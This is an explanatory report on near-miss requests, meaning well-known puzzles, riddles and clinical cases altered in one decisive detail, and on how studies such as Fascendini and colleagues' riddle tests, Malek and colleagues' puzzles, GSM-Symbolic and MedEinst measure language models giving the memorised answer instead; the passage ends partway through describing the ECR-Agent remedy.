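# Detecting requests that differ from a familiar task in one crucial detail

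## What a near-miss request is

A near-miss request closely matches a familiar task but contains one detail that changes the correct response. Language models often answer the familiar task instead. For example, a user might ask how a farmer and a goat can cross a river in a boat that holds the farmer and one other item. The correct answer is that they cross together in one trip. A model that makes the error gives the seven-crossing solution to the familiar puzzle, in which the farmer must also transport a wolf and a cabbage, even though the request mentions neither.

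The seven crossings come from a puzzle that dates back to at least the ninth century, in which the farmer has a wolf, a goat and a cabbage. The boat takes only one of them at a time, and he can't leave the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. The extra trips are needed only to keep those pairs apart, so a farmer with just a goat doesn't need them. *GIM* (2026), a set of test problems for language models, counts this puzzle among the reasoning problems that appear most often in training data, the text from which a model learns.

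The seven-trip reply above is an illustration, and real transcripts are messier. Mind Matters' *A Man, A Boat, and a Goat — and a Chatbot!* (2024) printed an exchange in which someone asked ChatGPT how a man and a goat could cross with a boat, and ChatGPT's plan ended with the man ferrying a cabbage. The economist Gary Smith, who wrote the article, then put the question to GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini, and all three added needless return trips. Newer models still make this kind of error. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on riddles and altered riddles with extended reasoning switched off, and all nine did worse on the altered versions.

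### Template, detail, answer

The *familiar template* is the well-known task, with its usual answer, that a near-miss request resembles. Here it is the puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. The *altered detail* is the word, number, condition or rule that separates the request from the template, which here is the shorter list of cargo. The *template answer*, here the seven crossings, is right for the template and wrong for the request. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) calls giving this answer "phantom recall", and *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) calls it "reasoning delirium".

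The altered detail can be in any part of a request. *Misguided Attention* (cpldcpu, 2024), a public collection of modified puzzles, includes a version of the river-crossing puzzle that keeps the wolf, the cabbage and all the eating rules but asks only how to get the goat across, which takes one trip. All the models tested gave a complex solution to the original problem. A variant in *GIM* instead adds weight limits and a dove that provides lift, which reduce the minimum to three crossings.

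Sometimes the detail is a single digit. Malek and colleagues started from a puzzle about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour, and the task is to work out whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, because a meeting either leaves the difference between two colour counts unchanged or changes it by three. If only one colour remained, the other two counts would both be zero, so the difference between them would have to reach zero. That requires a starting difference that is a multiple of three, and the starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. The answer is then yes, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, which turns all thirty of them maroon.

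### Neighbouring cases

The amount of text that changes is a poor guide to whether the correct answer changes. Folk versions of the river puzzle about a fox, a goose and some corn replace all three items, but the solution still takes seven crossings. Such a version is a *harmless rewording*, meaning that the wording differs but the correct answer stays the same. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) builds 677 pairs of this kind from school arithmetic problems by swapping the characters' names or writing "5 dollars" for "$5". A model that solves the original but fails the reworded version has made an error, but it has not missed a crucial detail, because the rewording did not affect the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) edits the same problems in two ways, by changing the numbers and by paraphrasing the text. It also checks the edits: changing the numbers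 should change the correct answer, and paraphrasing should not.

*Far novelty* also differs from a near miss. Someone might invent a board game with forty unfamiliar rules and ask for the best opening move. A model may well get this wrong, but there is no well-known answer for it to give instead of the right one. Near misses are difficult because the request looks ordinary.

A near-miss request contains everything needed to answer it, unlike a request that leaves information out. In 1841 Gustave Flaubert sent his sister a mock arithmetic problem that lists a ship's tonnage, cargo, passengers and heading, then asks for the captain's age. The right response is that nobody can tell. A near-miss request can be answered even if the answer is that the task is impossible. For example, cpldcpu's collection includes measuring 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug, and the numbers given are enough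 to prove that this can't be done. Some requests are harder to classify because an edit has removed too much. An article in International Policy Digest describes asking ChatGPT how a farmer transports a goat and a cabbage, with no mention of a river or a boat, and ChatGPT added a river and a wolf in its reply. That request resembles the template, but it is also underspecified, and a sensible reader might ask where the farmer is taking them. The distinction matters when interpreting evidence, because much of the research on what models register internally uses unanswerable questions, and a result about missing information may not carry over to a changed number.

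### Two errors, and why pairs need scoring together

A model can make two kinds of error. In a *missed difference*, it gives the template answer to a near-miss request. In a *false alarm*, it treats an ordinary or harmlessly reworded request as if it differed in an important way. For example, it might insist that the classic river puzzle must contain a twist and propose one trip. Making a model more suspicious will tend to reduce missed differences but increase false alarms, so a test that measures only missed differences will favor suspicious models.

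The standard remedy is the *matched pair*, a familiar item and a near-miss version that are as alike as possible apart from the altered detail. Fascendini and colleagues built 30 of them. In the familiar version of one pair, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and Friday is just a day of the week. The invented counts below are for three imaginary systems that each answer 100 such pairs.

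| Imaginary system | Familiar version right | Altered version right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always gives the template answer | 98 | 5 | 4 |
| Nearly always assumes a twist | 10 | 90 | 3 |
| Responds to the detail | 92 | 90 | 84 |

The system that assumes a twist and the one that responds to the detail score the same on the altered versions, but the familiar column separates them. The last column adds information because it can't be calculated from the other two. If a system gets a share *p* of familiar items right and a share *q* of altered ones, its share of pairs with both right can lie anywhere between *p* + *q* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *p* and *q*. Of two systems that score 70% in both columns, one could get both versions right in 40% of pairs and the other in 70%.

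*LLM+AL* (2025), a paper on planning problems, gives a small real example. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.0 Ultra all solved a basic seven-step river crossing but failed a six-step variant of it. OpenAI's o1-preview solved both, so it is the only one of the four models that passes the pair.

Fascendini and colleagues also gave their riddles to 100 people, who, unlike the models, did better on the altered versions than on the genuine riddles. Not all of their errors on the genuine riddles are necessarily false alarms, because those riddles are hard, and a person who has never heard the one about the cowboy's horse may not find the trick. Similarly, a model's wrong answer to an altered item counts as a missed difference only if it is the template answer or recognizably built from it, so an arithmetic slip does not count. A model can also miss the difference and still answer correctly. When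 Malek and colleagues gave o1 the altered chameleon puzzle, it correctly answered "yes" but used the remainder argument from the original, without noticing that purple and yellow could just pair off.

Pairs leave two gaps, each of which can be closed with an extra item. First, a system could pass every pair by checking whether the text matches the famous wording exactly and working from scratch whenever it doesn't. This would detect any change in the text, whether or not it matters. If the system is also meant to flag differences, it would raise a false alarm at the fox and the goose, so a fair test includes harmless rewordings. Second, the model may be unable to solve the altered problem even without a familiar template to mislead it. Malek and colleagues dealt with this by moving the altered puzzle into a new setting with the same logic. They replaced the chameleons with 31 Spurs fans,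 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch allegiance when they meet. If a model solves the football version but fails the chameleon version, it has the necessary skill, and it probably failed because the puzzle resembles the famous one.

### Winston's arch and contrast sets

The phrase "near miss" has an older use in artificial intelligence. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), studied how a program could learn concepts from scenes of toy blocks. His standard example was the arch, two upright blocks supporting a third. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, he compares the arch with a scene that has the same blocks but not the support relations. He calls this scene a near miss because it is not an arch but is not very different from one. Since only one thing differs, the learner can conclude from this single example that support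 is essential. From a second near miss, in which the uprights touch, it learns that they must stand apart.

Winston's learner had two advantages that a language model answering a request lacks. A teacher told it that the scene was not an arch, and it had an explicit description of an arch to compare the scene against. Nobody tells the model that the farmer's request is not the wolf puzzle. Without that label, the single difference that made near misses good lessons makes them easy to overlook.

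Half a century later, *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed a similar idea for testing language systems. It suggested that test builders make small edits to their test items that usually change the correct answer. For a picture of two chow dogs face to face, the caption "two similarly-colored chow dogs" is true, but changing "two" to "three" makes it false. A contrast set, written *C(x)*, is a sample of inputs *x′* within some small distance of an original item *x*, typically chosen so that the correct answer *y′* differs from the original answer *y*. The paper left the measure of distance to expert judgement. A model earns credit for *contrast consistency* on a set only if it gets every member right, which extends the "both right" column to larger groups. The paper describes adversarial examples, which are inputs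 edited to change a model's answer while the correct answer stays the same, as almost the opposite method. In this report's terms, an adversarial example is a rewording that ought to be harmless.

A near-miss request is then a contrast-set item whose original is famous, so the model has probably memorized the original's answer. Two of Gardner and colleagues' warnings also apply here. They warned that a contrast set can reveal a fault but can't prove its absence, since no one can write every possible edit. They also advised against testing edits on a model while writing them, because the test then drifts towards that model's particular weaknesses. Malek and colleagues, however, told their puzzle writers to check that large models still failed on each edited puzzle, and to try again if the models succeeded. This is a good way to collect failures but a worse way to estimate how common they are,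 so the resulting error rates are probably too high.

### Hidden states, probes and novelty scores

Researchers can't tell from a model's answers alone why it missed a detail, so they also examine its internal computations. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a stack of layers. The *hidden state* is the vector of numbers the model holds for a token at a given layer. Two requests that differ in one digit will share most of their tokens, and their hidden states may be very close together or far enough apart to distinguish the requests.

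A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from hidden states, such as whether a puzzle is in its original or altered form. If the probe succeeds on puzzles outside its training set, the hidden states contain information about that property, but the model may not use it. One way to test whether it does is *steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states during generation and checking whether the output changes.

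*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* means deciding whether an input comes from outside the kinds of data a model was trained on. Many detectors give each input a novelty score, often its distance from familiar examples. *Far-OOD* inputs are very different from the training classes, while *near-OOD* inputs are similar to them but still outside them. Near-miss requests may be even harder to detect than near-OOD inputs, since almost everything in them is familiar.

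The usual measure of such a detector is the *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a random novel input above a random familiar one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result depends heavily on which novel inputs are in the test. A detector that separates poems from tax forms may do no better than chance at separating a request about 13 chameleons from one about 15. The AUROC also doesn't set a threshold, so whoever deploys the detector still has to choose the score at which it raises a flag, which determines the number of false alarms.

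### Three places where the answer can go wrong

With these tools the failure divides into cases that look identical from outside:

1. **The detail is not encoded.** The hidden states for the altered chameleon puzzle carry no usable trace of the second 15. No detector that reads those states can then recover it.
2. **The detail is encoded but not recognized as a mismatch.** A probe can read that there are 15 purple chameleons, but nothing in the model marks this as a departure from the famous version. Here it might help to put the familiar version alongside for comparison.
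3. **The mismatch is recognized but does not change the output.** The model carries a signal that this is not the usual puzzle and produces the template answer anyway. A detector could still use that signal to warn the user.

One of Malek and colleagues' transcripts shows how hard it is to tell a near-miss request from the familiar task by reading. The familiar task describes Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, and asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is bank teller, because two things together can't be more probable than one of them alone. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more probably a bank teller or active in that movement, so the second option is now correct. OpenAI's o1 replied that this was a version of a well-known problem, set out the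 options of the "classic form", and chose bank teller.

The mention of a classic form looks like the third case, a difference detected and then ignored. It could equally be a stock phrase that appears in any discussion of Linda, in which case o1 may never have detected the mismatch. Malek and colleagues couldn't settle such questions because most of the models they tested were closed, so they could read the replies and any available reasoning traces but not the hidden states.

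## How often models answer the familiar puzzle instead of the one asked

Two studies have measured this error by giving models well-known puzzles and altered versions of them. Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from 30 riddles, and the average accuracy of nine models fell from 84.9% on the originals to 50.7% on the altered versions. Malek and colleagues made 97 famous logic puzzles trivially easy, and all ten models they scored did worse on the easy versions. The main objection to such results is that the altered questions may be ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong may reflect a reasonable reading.

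### Riddles with the trick removed

The test set includes a version of the cowboy riddle with Sunday in place of Friday and a stay of one night, so the cowboy rides out on Monday. In another riddle, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, yet one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg still in it. In the altered version, only five people take an egg.

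Each model received each of the 60 items ten times, in separate calls, with an instruction to give one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. The researchers dropped 87 of the 5,400 responses because they were missing or too ambiguous to classify. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not one of the nine models tested, classified the responses, and it agreed closely with a person who independently coded 240 of them. No model ran in thinking mode (extended reasoning), so the results cover only quick answers.

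The averages hide a large spread between models. The last column of the table comes from a separate memory test.

| Model | Genuine riddles right (%) | Altered riddles right (%) | Drop (points) | Riddles recalled almost word for word (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 63.1 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 10.0 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3 | 47.0 | 47.3 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 43.2 | 27 |
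| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 42.7 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0 | 39.3 | 38.7 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 17.4 | 10 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5 | 50.7 | 22.8 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4 | 50.4 | 23.0 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the genuine riddles and lowest on the altered ones, so choosing a model by its riddle score would have meant choosing the one that fails most often when the trick is missing. Apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is an exception to almost every pattern in the table, the three models weakest on genuine riddles were the three strongest on altered ones. The paper scores the two versions separately, but the top two models' scores are extreme enough to narrow down the share of pairs each got entirely right. That share must be between about 32% and 35% for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 82% and 86% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

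The judge also labelled each response as literal or "inventive", meaning that it relied on wordplay or some other reinterpretation. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% were inventive. This percentage is only a rough guide to how often models missed the change. For example, one altered riddle reads "Feed me I live, give me water I thrive", and the expected answer is a plant or any other living thing. A model that answers "fire" has given the template answer, but a model that makes up new wordplay also counts as inventive. A few of the original riddles also have literal answers. A sponge really is full of holes and holds water, so a model that repeats "sponge" for the altered version would probably count as literal.

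### Recall of the original

Models may do well on genuine riddles because they have seen the answers. To test this, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words in each genuine riddle, told it to continue the text exactly, and scored how closely the continuation matched the original. They chose 40% because a shorter opening often fails to identify the riddle, while a longer one leaves little to complete except a stock ending such as "How is that possible?". All nine models reproduced the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, almost word for word, but there were other riddles that no model could reproduce this closely.

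Across the nine models, those that recalled more riddles also solved more of the genuine ones, with a rank correlation of 0.88. That alone proves little, since larger models may be better at both. Comparing the two versions of each riddle is more informative. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. (The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.) If a model would otherwise solve each version half the time, this means it would solve the genuine riddle about 59% of the time and the altered one about 43% of the time.

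General ability doesn't easily explain the opposite directions, because it should help with both versions. The analysis also gave each model and each riddle its own baseline, so the result doesn't just reflect a few weak models or a few confusing riddles. The result is still a correlation, and the test measured recall of the riddle's text, not its answer.

A model can remember a riddle and still answer an altered version correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles almost verbatim as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but it answered 86.0% of the altered versions correctly, while Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34.6% correctly. The study doesn't explain this difference.

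### The human comparison

The 100 participants were adults from Princeton University's participant pool. Each wrote answers to six riddles, three genuine and three altered, with no time limit. People got 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones, whereas the models did better on the genuine riddles.

The participants probably knew the riddles less well than the models did, so the comparison doesn't establish that people read the question in front of them while models don't. The researchers excluded any trial in which the participant already knew the riddle, and they lost only eight of 600 trials this way, which suggests that few participants knew the riddles to begin with. Someone who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy's horse has no remembered answer to give by mistake. To test whether people make the same error, the experiment would have needed riddles that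 they know by heart. Participants also answered a mixture of genuine and altered riddles, while the models saw each item alone. A person who has just answered a plain question may be readier to accept that the next one is plain too.

The human scores are more useful as a check on the test items. Most people who took the altered riddles at face value found an acceptable answer, so the models' 50.7% can't be explained by the questions being generally hard or unintelligible. People scored 80.5%, which is a fairer standard for judging the models than 100%.

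### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues edited their puzzles by hand so that the answer became obvious. In one original puzzle, 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 lockers open. The altered version stops after the second person, which leaves 50 open, but Gemini answered 10 to both versions.

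This study included models that reason at length before answering, such as o1, o3 and DeepSeek R1. They generally did better than the others but still made the error. On the full set of 97, o3 had the smallest drop, from 87.6% on the originals to 74.2% on the altered versions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had the largest, from 79.4% to 17.5%. The paper's text gives the range of drops as 9.1 to 54 points, which doesn't match the scores it prints. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and the newer ones did better overall, so the percentages are probably out of date.

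To see how many errors came from the familiar puzzle, four annotators also read eight models' solutions and looked for assumptions or steps carried over from the original. o1 got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong. Of those 39 solutions, 32 contained carried-over material, and 22 of the 32 repeated the original solution almost exactly. The corresponding numbers for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 36, 30 and 20. If every wrong answer with such material counts as a missed difference, the models missed the difference in between 31% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 75% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the altered puzzles. These rates are for puzzles that the writers selected partly because models failed them.

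Models sometimes carried over material from a puzzle other than the one that had been altered. One altered question is how many socks a man must take from a dark drawer to have one for each foot, whether or not they match. The answer is two. The original puzzle required a pair of black socks, and its answer was 38. o1 answered four, which is the solution to a different sock puzzle about getting a matching pair from three colors.

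### Separating inability from familiar wording

Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting with the same logic and answer, for example by replacing the chameleons with football fans. A model that can't do the reasoning should fail both versions equally often, so a better score on the rewritten version suggests that the familiar wording caused some of the failures.

All nine models in this part of the study did better on the rewritten versions:

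| Model | Original (%) | Altered (%) | Rewritten (%) | Gain from rewriting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 | 9 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 | 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 | 6 |
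| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 | 5 |

The o3 row shows why the third version is useful. On these 64 puzzles, o3 did slightly better on the altered versions than on the originals, so comparing only those two would have revealed no problem. But the altered versions are supposed to be much easier, and o3 did better still once the wording changed. A five-point difference is only about three puzzles, though, which could be luck for a single model. The stronger evidence is that all nine models moved in the same direction.

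The researchers' selection rules probably exaggerate these gains. They chose altered puzzles that models had failed, and they kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it had also solved it. o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrote the puzzles, so their own gains are the least trustworthy. Models that did no rewriting also gained, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 8 points and GPT-4o by 19.

Annotators found traces of the original puzzle in most of o1's failures, yet rewriting the puzzles in a new setting only cut its failure rate from 50% to 41%. The two results cover different sets, since the annotators read all 97 solutions and only 64 puzzles have a rewritten version, but that probably doesn't fully explain the mismatch. The football fans in the rewritten version still follow the chameleons' rules, and a model that has seen a puzzle in many forms may connect the two. In that case,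 rewriting removes only part of the familiar template's influence, and the drop in failures understates that influence. It's also possible that o1 can't solve some of these supposedly trivial puzzles, or that their wording is unclear in both versions.

### When the test item is ambiguous

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tested models on variants of problems from GSM8K, a popular collection of school arithmetic questions. Some variants added a clause that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. The added clauses lowered every model's accuracy, by over 65% for Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this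 as evidence that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) reports a March 2026 re-run. Apple had not released the original questions with added clauses, so the re-run used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new ones in the same style. Across all 945 usable questions, accuracy dropped by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then classified the added clause as truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. On those 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no drop.

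Some of the clauses were clearly rejected for good reason. In one, three of a basketball player's shots were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which plausibly changes his total. Another gave last month's sale price alongside the current one. One clause that passed offered a discount on purchases of 50 or more anchors, but the customer was buying fewer. The post argues that a model that acts on an ambiguous clause is making a sensible guess, since people don't usually mention that some of the fruit is small unless it matters.

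The re-run used GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original paper came out. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found that GPT-4o's score dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. That drop also disappeared on the filtered questions, so progress in newer models can't fully explain the change.

However, the filter has a weakness, because deciding that a clause is irrelevant takes much the same skill that the questions test. A language model that keeps only the clauses it classifies as clearly irrelevant will tend to keep the ones that other language models can ignore, and it may discard valid but tricky questions along with the ambiguous ones. Claude Opus also served as an auditor and kept 36% of the questions, against 12% for GPT-5.5, and their selections agreed only weakly. The drop was statistically indistinguishable from zero under either auditor,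 which eases the concern somewhat. But with only 117 questions and accuracy of around 95%, sampling error is about four points either way, so the re-run can rule out a 30-point drop on the filtered questions but not a drop of two or three points. It also can't show that the unreleased originals were ambiguous. The kiwi question seems fairly clear, because small kiwis still count as kiwis.

These arithmetic questions aren't near misses either, because the added clause leaves the correct answer unchanged. A model that subtracts the small kiwis has reacted to an irrelevant detail, which is closer to a false alarm than to a missed difference. The size of the drop therefore doesn't directly measure how models handle near-miss requests, in the original study or in the re-run. The warning that a test may count a reasonable interpretation as an error still applies to those requests.

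A re-analysis questions another part of the same study, in which only names and numbers changed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in accuracy for only eight. The new questions also tended to contain larger numbers, which make the arithmetic harder, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of those cases. The riddle and puzzle studies report much larger drops, but generalizing beyond the items tested is a problem for them too. Running a model ten times on 30 riddles gives a precise score for those riddles but much less information about riddles in general. Długosz and colleagues accounted for this problem by repeatedly resampling whole question templates. The main analysis in Fascendini and colleagues lets riddles differ in difficulty but assumes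 that the alteration affects each one equally, so its very small p-values overstate how far the result generalizes.

### Which study is more exposed

The riddle study is more open to the criticism that its questions are ambiguous. Many of its altered items still end with "How is this possible?", which implies there is something to explain, and several have no single correct answer. In one altered riddle, for example, the solver has to name something that belongs to you but that no one else uses, and the suggested answer is a toothbrush.

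Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer per item, but while marking the responses they found that other answers also worked. Their main results therefore use permissive scoring, which accepts any listed alternative that resolves the question logically. In the Monday version of the cowboy riddle, for example, a model is marked correct if it replies that the horse is named Sunday and the man left on a Monday. This reply uses the old trick, but nothing in the question rules it out. The models' scores drop under both strict and permissive scoring, so the drop doesn't depend on penalizing valid alternatives.

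Permissive scoring doesn't account for readers who think the question contains a mistake. One altered riddle describes something that speaks with a mouth, hears with ears, has a body and feels the wind. The accepted answer is a person, but someone who knows the original might assume that the writer had garbled it and answer "an echo". The memory result can't show whether a model repeated the original answer blindly or treated the change as a mistake, because both require remembering the original. The human scores don't help distinguish these either, since hardly any of the participants knew the riddles.

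The puzzle study is less exposed to this problem, because most of its answers follow from the facts given. The writers also added text to some puzzles to rule out other readings. For example, when they reduced a sock puzzle to a single color, they stated that left and right socks have the same shape, so that any two would make a pair. The rewritten puzzles also help, because they have the same logic as the altered ones. A gap in that logic should lower both scores, so it can't easily explain the difference between them. It could still inflate the overall failure rates, and the study has no human scores to show by how much.

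Models may answer the familiar puzzle because they suspect a typing error in the altered one. The rewritten versions can't rule this out, because they also remove the resemblance to the famous original that would prompt the suspicion, but some of the transcripts can. One original asks how four people and their supplies can cross a river in a boat that carries 100 kg, and the altered version raises the limit to 300 kg. A model that took 300 for a typing error would probably mention it or work with 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added up the load, got 290 kg and noted that this was within the 300 kg limit. It then claimed that the four people couldn't all cross together because the boat could only carry 300 kg, and proposed five crossings.

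## Clinical cases in which one finding changes the diagnosis

Language models also miss crucial details in medical cases, where the familiar template is the typical picture of a disease rather than a famous text. In *MedEinst*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 5,383 matched pairs of patient descriptions, in which a changed finding makes the original diagnosis wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly, but in 61% of those pairs it gave the same diagnosis for the changed case. The paper concludes that stronger models can be more prone to this error, but its data support that claim only weakly.

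The name MedEinst refers to the *Einstellung effect*, in which someone keeps using a known solution that no longer fits. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with water jars. His participants learned to measure 100 quarts with jars of 21, 127 and 3 quarts by filling the largest, then pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems of this kind, they had to measure 25 quarts with jars of 28, 76 and 3. The learned method gives 42, and many failed to see that they could simply fill the 28-quart jar and pour off 3.

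### How MedEinst builds a pair

The cases come from DDXPlus, a dataset of synthetic patients with 49 possible diseases. Chen and colleagues built the pairs in four steps:

1. They kept only patients whose correct diagnosis and strongest competitor differed in probability by less than 0.5%.
2. A language model turned each patient's record into a first-person description.
3. A language model picked out the phrase that best separated the correct diagnosis from its competitor. It then chose a finding of similar weight that is typical of the competitor, and rewrote the one sentence to contain it.
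4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the altered case, and the pair stayed in if at least two of them accepted the new diagnosis.

Four physicians then checked a sample of 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

The first step makes even the original cases close calls. A model that picks the competitor on an original case is marked wrong, though the dataset rates the two diagnoses as almost equally likely. This may partly explain why no model got much more than half of the originals right. The fourth step is fairly lenient, since the judges decided whether the new diagnosis was plausible and likely, not whether it was now more likely than the old one.

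One pair describes a 22-year-old smoker with sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He is short of breath, with a fast heartbeat and low blood oxygen, and a family member has had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the original version, he has also had a spontaneous pneumothorax before, and the correct diagnosis is a new pneumothorax. In the altered version, he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg and can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism. Everything else stays the same, including the family history, which still suggests pneumothorax. The baseline model diagnosed pneumothorax both times.

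### What the trap rate counts

*Baseline accuracy* is the share of original cases that a model diagnoses correctly. The *bias trap rate* is the share of those correctly diagnosed cases for which the model repeats the original diagnosis on the altered version. *Robust accuracy* is the share of all pairs of original and altered cases in which the model diagnoses both correctly.

GPT-5, for example, diagnosed the original case correctly in about 2,923 of the 5,383 pairs. In about 1,516 of these, it repeated the same diagnosis for the altered case, which gives a trap rate of 51.9%. It got both versions right in about 849 pairs. In the remaining 558 or so, it named a third disease for the altered case, which is an error but doesn't count towards the trap rate.

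The table gives this breakdown for all 15 models. The last two columns follow from the paper's baseline accuracy, robust accuracy and trap rate.

| Model | Original right (%) | Of those: repeated old diagnosis (trap rate, %) | Of those: altered case right (%) | Of those: third disease (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 47 | 26 | 27 |
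| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 66 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44 | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 46 | 27 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
| QwQ-32B | 41 | 45 | 27 | 28 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 41 | 54 | 29 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 43 | 28 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| GLM-4.6 | 40 | 48 | 28 | 24 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 28 | 54 | 22 | 24 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 37 | 21 | 42 |
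| Llama3-Med42-8B (medical) | 7 | 44 | 18 | 38 |

### Are stronger models more susceptible?

Chen and colleagues call the pattern "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They suggest that larger models learn the usual link between symptoms and diseases so well that they overlook evidence against it. They point to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have the two highest baseline accuracies but trap rates above 50%.

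Across the 15 models, the correlation between baseline accuracy and trap rate is 0.49. With so few models, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The result also depends on which models are included, and the correlation falls to 0.26 without the two smallest medical models. Among the ten general-purpose models alone, it is 0.76, or 0.60 without Gemini, so the claim may hold for that group. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because in the Qwen3 family the 14-billion-parameter model has a higher trap rate than the 32- and 235-billion-parameter models.

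A weak model can also have a low trap rate. A system that picked one of the 49 diseases at random would have a trap rate of about 2%, because it would rarely name the same disease twice. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, but it avoided the old diagnosis mostly by giving a different wrong one. It was right on only 21% of the altered cases that counted towards that rate, compared with 29% for GPT-5.

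If the measure is instead how often a model gets the altered case right after getting the original right, the correlation with baseline accuracy is 0.42 in the other direction. The stronger models then look slightly better, but this correlation is no more conclusive than the first. Among the general-purpose models other than Gemini, there is practically no relationship. Gemini 2.5 Pro stands out, with a high trap rate and few altered cases right, but a single model doesn't establish a trend. Baichuan-M2 had lower baseline accuracy than Gemini and did worse on both measures.

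The proposed explanation only partly fits GPT-5's errors. In a separate analysis, GPT-5 sorted its own errors by what it had written before answering, and human experts checked a subset. In just over 35% of the errors, it never mentioned the decisive finding. In the rest, it mentioned the finding but either gave it too little thought or explained it away.

### ECR-Agent

Chen and colleagues also built a remedy, ECR-Agent, which makes a model check the evidence for each candidate disease before it settles on one. It runs on Qwen3-32B and works through a case as follows:

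1. The model lists five candidate diagnoses. Separately, it summarizes the findings without reference to any diagnosis and marks each as present, absent or not mentioned.
2. The system links the findings to the candidates in a graph, using stored graphs of what each disease looks like.
3. It searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, and Open Targets, a database that links genes and drugs to diseases, for findings that would separate the candidates. The model then labels how each one bears on each disease.
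4. For each candidate, it works out what else the patient should have and rereads the case for it. If an expected finding is missing, the candidate gets a penalty.
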